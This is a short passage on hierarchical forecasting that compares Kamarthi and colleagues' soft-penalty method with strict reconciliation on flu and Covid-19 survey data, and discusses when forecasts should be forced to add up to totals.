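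Kamarthi and colleagues argue that strict consistency hurts forecasts of such data, but their results are mixed. For flu, a model that ignored the hierarchy had an average error of 12.8%, while two versions of a method that reconciles the forecasts had errors of 15.4% and 17.6%. For the Covid-19 survey, the same two versions had errors of 13.8% and 13.0%, lower than the 15.4% without reconciliation, although their full probability forecasts scored slightly worse. Kamarthi and colleagues' own method, which uses a soft penalty, did best on both, with errors of 8.9% and 9.7%. It also did well on the datasets with consistent totals, so its flexibility can't be the only reason for its accuracy.

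Whether to enforce a constraint that the data violate depends on why they violate it. *CoRe* (2025) creates inconsistent test data by deleting a random fifth of the lowest-level series, so the totals still include the deleted series. Forcing the remaining series to add up to those totals would make them systematically too large. With flu data, the choice also depends on the purpose of the forecast. A hospital planner who needs the actual number of cases should make the regions add up, while someone predicting the next published figures should not.
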